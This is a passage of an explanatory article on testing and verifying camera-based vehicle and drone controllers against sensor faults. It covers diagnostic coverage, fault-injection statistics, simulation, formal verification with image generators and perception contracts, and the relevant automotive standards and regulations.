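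If a monitor missed half of all episodes, about 99 per cent of crashes would happen without a timely warning. That share hardly distinguishes a good monitor from a bad one. The nine Tesla crashes show that the monitor can miss common conditions with fatal results, but not how often it does.

Finding that out requires data from drives that ended safely. NASA's engineers understood what happened on the helicopter's sixth flight because they had its flight data, even though it landed intact. A company with a fleet of cars could take a random sample of drives, have people mark every stretch where the images were too poor to drive by, and count how many of those stretches raised an alarm from the monitor.

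## How is a camera-based controller tested against sensor faults before use?

Before a machine enters service, its developers have no ordinary drives to sample, so they have to create the faults themselves. They need to list the faults and severities they tried, measure how the whole machine responds when its actions change what the camera sees next, and find out what share of the dangerous faults it detects in time. Recorded images, simulations, test tracks and mathematical proofs each provide part of this evidence.

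### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers call the share of dangerous faults that a machine's safety mechanisms catch its diagnostic coverage. Each kind of fault counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In this invented example, a camera has three kinds of dangerous fault:

| Fault | Faults per billion hours | Share detected in time | Undetected faults per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 400 | 99% | 4 |
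| Frozen image | 80 | 95% | 4 |
| Camera turned in its mount | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 94.4% | 28 |

Misalignment makes up 4 per cent of the faults but 71 per cent of the undetected ones. A better check that caught 99.9 per cent of black images would raise coverage only to 95.1 per cent, while a monitor that caught half of the misalignments would raise it to 96.4 per cent.

The figure depends heavily on which faults the engineers include. If they left misalignment out of the table, coverage would be 98.3 per cent, but the camera would be no safer. The figure also depends on when the faults occur. In the openpilot experiment, the program missed a larger share of hazards when faults began at random times than when they began in dangerous situations.

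A detection counts only if it occurs within the fault-tolerant time interval. Coverage must also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm constantly would achieve 100 per cent coverage.

It takes many tests to show that a monitor catches nearly all faults of a given kind. If engineers inject 299 such faults and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of such faults in general. A monitor with a lower detection rate would catch all 299 less than 5 per cent of the time. If the monitor misses one fault, they need 473 trials to reach the same conclusion. The result applies only to the mix of severities and situations from which they drew the trials.

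### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged-image benchmark | How much the listed faults change the model's output | Whether the machine would fail, since its actions don't affect the images |
| Closed-loop simulation | How often the machine fails with the listed faults and scenarios | Whether the simulated faults, images and movements match real ones |
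| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real onboard computer keeps up and responds correctly | Whether the simulated surroundings are realistic |
| Track test | Whether the real machine copes with real faults in a few situations | Rare situations and low failure rates |
| Formal verification | That no starting state in a given range leads to failure, for any image in a given set | Images outside the set |

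In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect real components, such as the onboard computer, to a simulation of the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, note that these tests can usually reproduce only a few kinds of fault without high costs or equipment damage. Simulation alone is more flexible, but trying every fault in every scenario takes too much computing time.

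The TIARA method works in two steps. It first injects faults into a neural network in isolation to find the layers where they do the most damage, then simulates complete drives with faults in those layers only. For two lane-keeping functions on nine combinations of road, light and weather, this cut the computing effort by a factor of up to 43 compared with testing every fault. The results closely matched those from a hardware-in-the-loop test.

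The faults in TIARA are in the chip that runs the network, not in the camera. If a developer screened camera faults the same way, by trying them all on recorded images and simulating only the worst, they could discard faults that matter. In the model-car experiment by Khound and colleagues, the steering errors on recorded images had little relation to how far each fault pushed the moving car off its path.

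### Aero-VPA: accurate on recordings, unable to fly

A controller can be accurate on recorded data and still fail in flight, even when the camera works perfectly. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a neural network to fly a drone through simulated forests using a colour and depth camera. The network learned from about 5.5 million frames from flights by an expert program that had information the drone lacks. On recorded flights not used in training, the median error of its velocity commands was 0.02 metres per second. When the network flew the drone in simulation, it completed none of 60 missions, so its true success rate is probably below 5 per cent.

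To find the cause, Lee took recorded moments and replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing either the image or the goal changed the network's command by a median of only 0.01 metres per second. Replacing the last command the drone had received, which was also an input, changed the new command by 0.85 metres per second, because the network had learned to copy its last command.

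Repeating the last command works almost perfectly on recordings, because the expert's commands differ by only about 0.02 metres per second from one frame to the next. But in flight, the last command comes from the network, not the expert. A drone that keeps repeating it doesn't steer around trees, much as the car in the lane-keeping example kept moving left when its image froze.

Such a controller, like the robots that had memorised where objects usually are, would probably do well on a damaged-image benchmark because it hardly uses its camera, though Lee did not test this. Developers can check for this reliance on memory by running the swap test before the benchmark, since a controller that uses its camera should respond to a different scene.

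Lee then retrained the network on situations it had got itself into, with the expert program supplying the correct commands. The best version completed 21 per cent of 180 missions. Adding a safety layer that keeps a 15-second record of nearby obstacles and overrides risky commands raised this to 52 per cent and cut crashes from 72 to 22 per cent. The layer detects obstacles using the same camera's depth readings, so a camera fault could impair it too. Lee has planned but not yet run hardware-in-the-loop tests, and measured the software's speed on a cloud graphics card instead of the drone's small computer.

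### Formal verification with generated images

Simulated flights can miss a starting state that leads to a crash. Formal verification mathematically checks every starting state in a range, but it needs a mathematical description of what the camera sees. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) provides this description by replacing the camera with a generator, a neural network that produces images.

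*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second and steers by a camera on its wing. The controller receives a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from a colour original of 200 by 360. The paper lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the calculation feasible. Even if each pixel in the smaller picture could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pictures, and hardly any would look like a runway.

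Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two extra numbers. These represent differences between pictures from the same position, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. The researchers connected the generator's output to the controller's input, which gave them a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128. The proof then takes four steps:

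1. Divide the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384, cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller can output, for any state in the cell and any image the generator can produce there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark all cells off the runway as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeat until no new cells qualify.

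Suppose a cell covers distances of 2.00 to 2.17 metres from the centre line and headings that point 1.0 to 1.5 degrees away from it. In one second, the aircraft travels 5 metres and moves 0.09 to 0.13 metres further out, so it ends up 2.09 to 2.30 metres from the line. That range overlaps two cells, and the calculation treats all of both cells as reachable, including parts the aircraft can't get to. A marked cell may therefore be safe. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft can never leave the runway as long as the images match the generator's.

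The proof covered every position on the runway, provided that the aircraft started within 10 degrees of the runway's direction. In those cases, the controller brought the aircraft close to the centre line within 16 seconds and kept it there.

This proof does not cover camera faults. The training images show a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left noise, other weather and other times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs by a fifth because the generator produced odd pictures near the limits. They checked the generator's coverage by measuring the distance from each training image to the most similar image the generator can produce. This check can reveal missing runway markings but not missing camera faults, because the training images contain no faults.

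### Emergency braking and the missing faults

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied the approach to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The study divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Using an image generator from earlier work, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics card.

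Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car cannot brake hard enough, not because of errors in perception. Full braking slows this car at 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. For about 31.5 per cent of the starting states, no controller could avoid a crash.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a new generator for colour images, with the height of the sun as an explicit input. Their proofs hold for any height from the horizon to directly overhead, even if it changes at every step, so they cover lasting changes in light as well as flicker. They have proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, and nearly all of the rest are still unanalysed. The generated pictures typically differ from the simulator's by 30 brightness levels out of 255, and no proof links the generator to a real camera.

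The most accurate of three networks for estimating distance was harder to verify than a simpler one. Its average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler network, but in about ten hours of computing the researchers could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network.

The sun's height is the only condition that varies, so this image set contains no camera faults either. An even film of condensation might be fairly easy to add, because its effect is similar to rescaling and shifting the brightness of each colour channel, which is partly how the generator already represents changes in light. Mud would need new training images that show it in different places.

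A frozen image is harder to include, because the image depends on where the car was when the freeze began. The calculation would need that distance as a third variable. Dividing it into 100 steps would turn 10,000 cells into a million. At the same average time per cell, the calculation would take about 100,000 hours of computing.

### Perception contracts

Another way to avoid modelling the camera is to assume a limit on the perception error and prove that the machine is safe within it. Miao and colleagues describe a perception contract, which lists the readings the perception software may produce in each true state. The contract must satisfy conformance, meaning the real readings are always on the list, and correctness, meaning the machine stays in its safe region whichever listed reading the controller receives.

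In the lane-keeping loop, the car's next offset is 0.8 times its current offset minus 0.2 times the perception error. A centred car has 0.85 metres of lane on each side. We can prove without using any images that a car starting in its lane stays there if the error never exceeds 0.85 metres, since its next offset is then at most 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.85 metres.

Under the contract, testing a fault means measuring whether it can push the error beyond 0.85 metres. A constant bias of 0.3 metres is within the limit, so the car drives off centre but stays in its lane. If the image freezes at a reading of 0.1 metres, the error exceeds the limit once the car is more than 0.75 metres left of the centre.

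Conformance is the weak point because researchers can check it only with examples. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen images from a muddy camera all stay within the limit. Up to 0.3 per cent of such images could still exceed it, or three to four a minute at 20 images a second. One such image would rarely push this car out of its lane, but the proof would no longer apply.

Newer methods also start from assumed limits. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates which states remain safe under the worst error within a given bound, and reports much tighter guarantees than earlier tools. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) assumes only that probabilities lie within certain ranges, and also checks whether the result holds where the machine will operate. With data from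 a fleet of cars with dirty lenses, this check could show that a guarantee based on clean images does not hold for that fleet.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, grades hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics from A to D. The target for grade D is that at least 99 per cent of failures in the safety-related electronics either cannot cause the hazard on their own or are covered by a safety mechanism. The target is 97 per cent for grade C and 90 per cent for grade B, and separate targets limit latent faults. These figures count random failures of electronic parts, so they would normally exclude a dirty lens or a slipped mount.

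ISO 21448 covers performance limitations, such as the effects of fog or low sun on a working camera. Developers have to search for such conditions, including ones nobody anticipated, and show that the remaining risk is within a limit they set and justify themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, such as how to derive safety requirements for a trained model and choose its data. It does not set a minimum score on damaged images.

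A single fault can fall under all three standards. Moisture in a camera may mist the picture, which ISO 21448 covers, and cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on misty pictures, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers. If the moisture then short-circuits the electronics, ISO 26262 applies. A company that assigns each standard to a different team could easily fail to test the whole sequence.

The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, publishes specifications for the data link between camera and computer. Its CSI-2 protocol adds a checksum to each packet of image data, and its Camera Service Extensions add a message counter and a stronger checksum. Like other data-stream checks, these can detect most cases of lost or damaged data, but not a dirty lens or a tilted camera.

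A United Nations forum adopted rules for fully automated cars on June 24, 2026, with support from the US, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the rules, manufacturers must provide evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and monitor performance in service. The United Nations (2026) received the text of one version, UN Regulation No. 185, on July 28 and then issued a notice. That version counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. A forum official expects it to take effect in January 2027.

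Manufacturers have to consider sensor failures. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes a paragraph that requires the safety concept to cover "nominal, critical, and failure situations", and gives a broken sensor as an example of a failure situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley also found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the parallel global regulation. A manufacturer therefore has to explain how it tested camera failures, but apparently does not have to reach any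 particular diagnostic coverage.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs, sets more specific rules for what a failing car must do. If the person who should take over from a partly automated car does not respond, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, the car must at least be able to stop in its own lane. A car with failed cameras can change lanes safely only if its other sensors can still detect whether the next lane is free.

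The new UN rules do not cover driver-assistance systems. A separate UN regulation for those systems, published on EUR-Lex, allows for the possibility that a system will not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to remain in control at all times. Far more cars have driver assistance than are covered by the new rules. Robotaxi fleets in China and the US had about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, while NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance covers 3.2 million vehicles.
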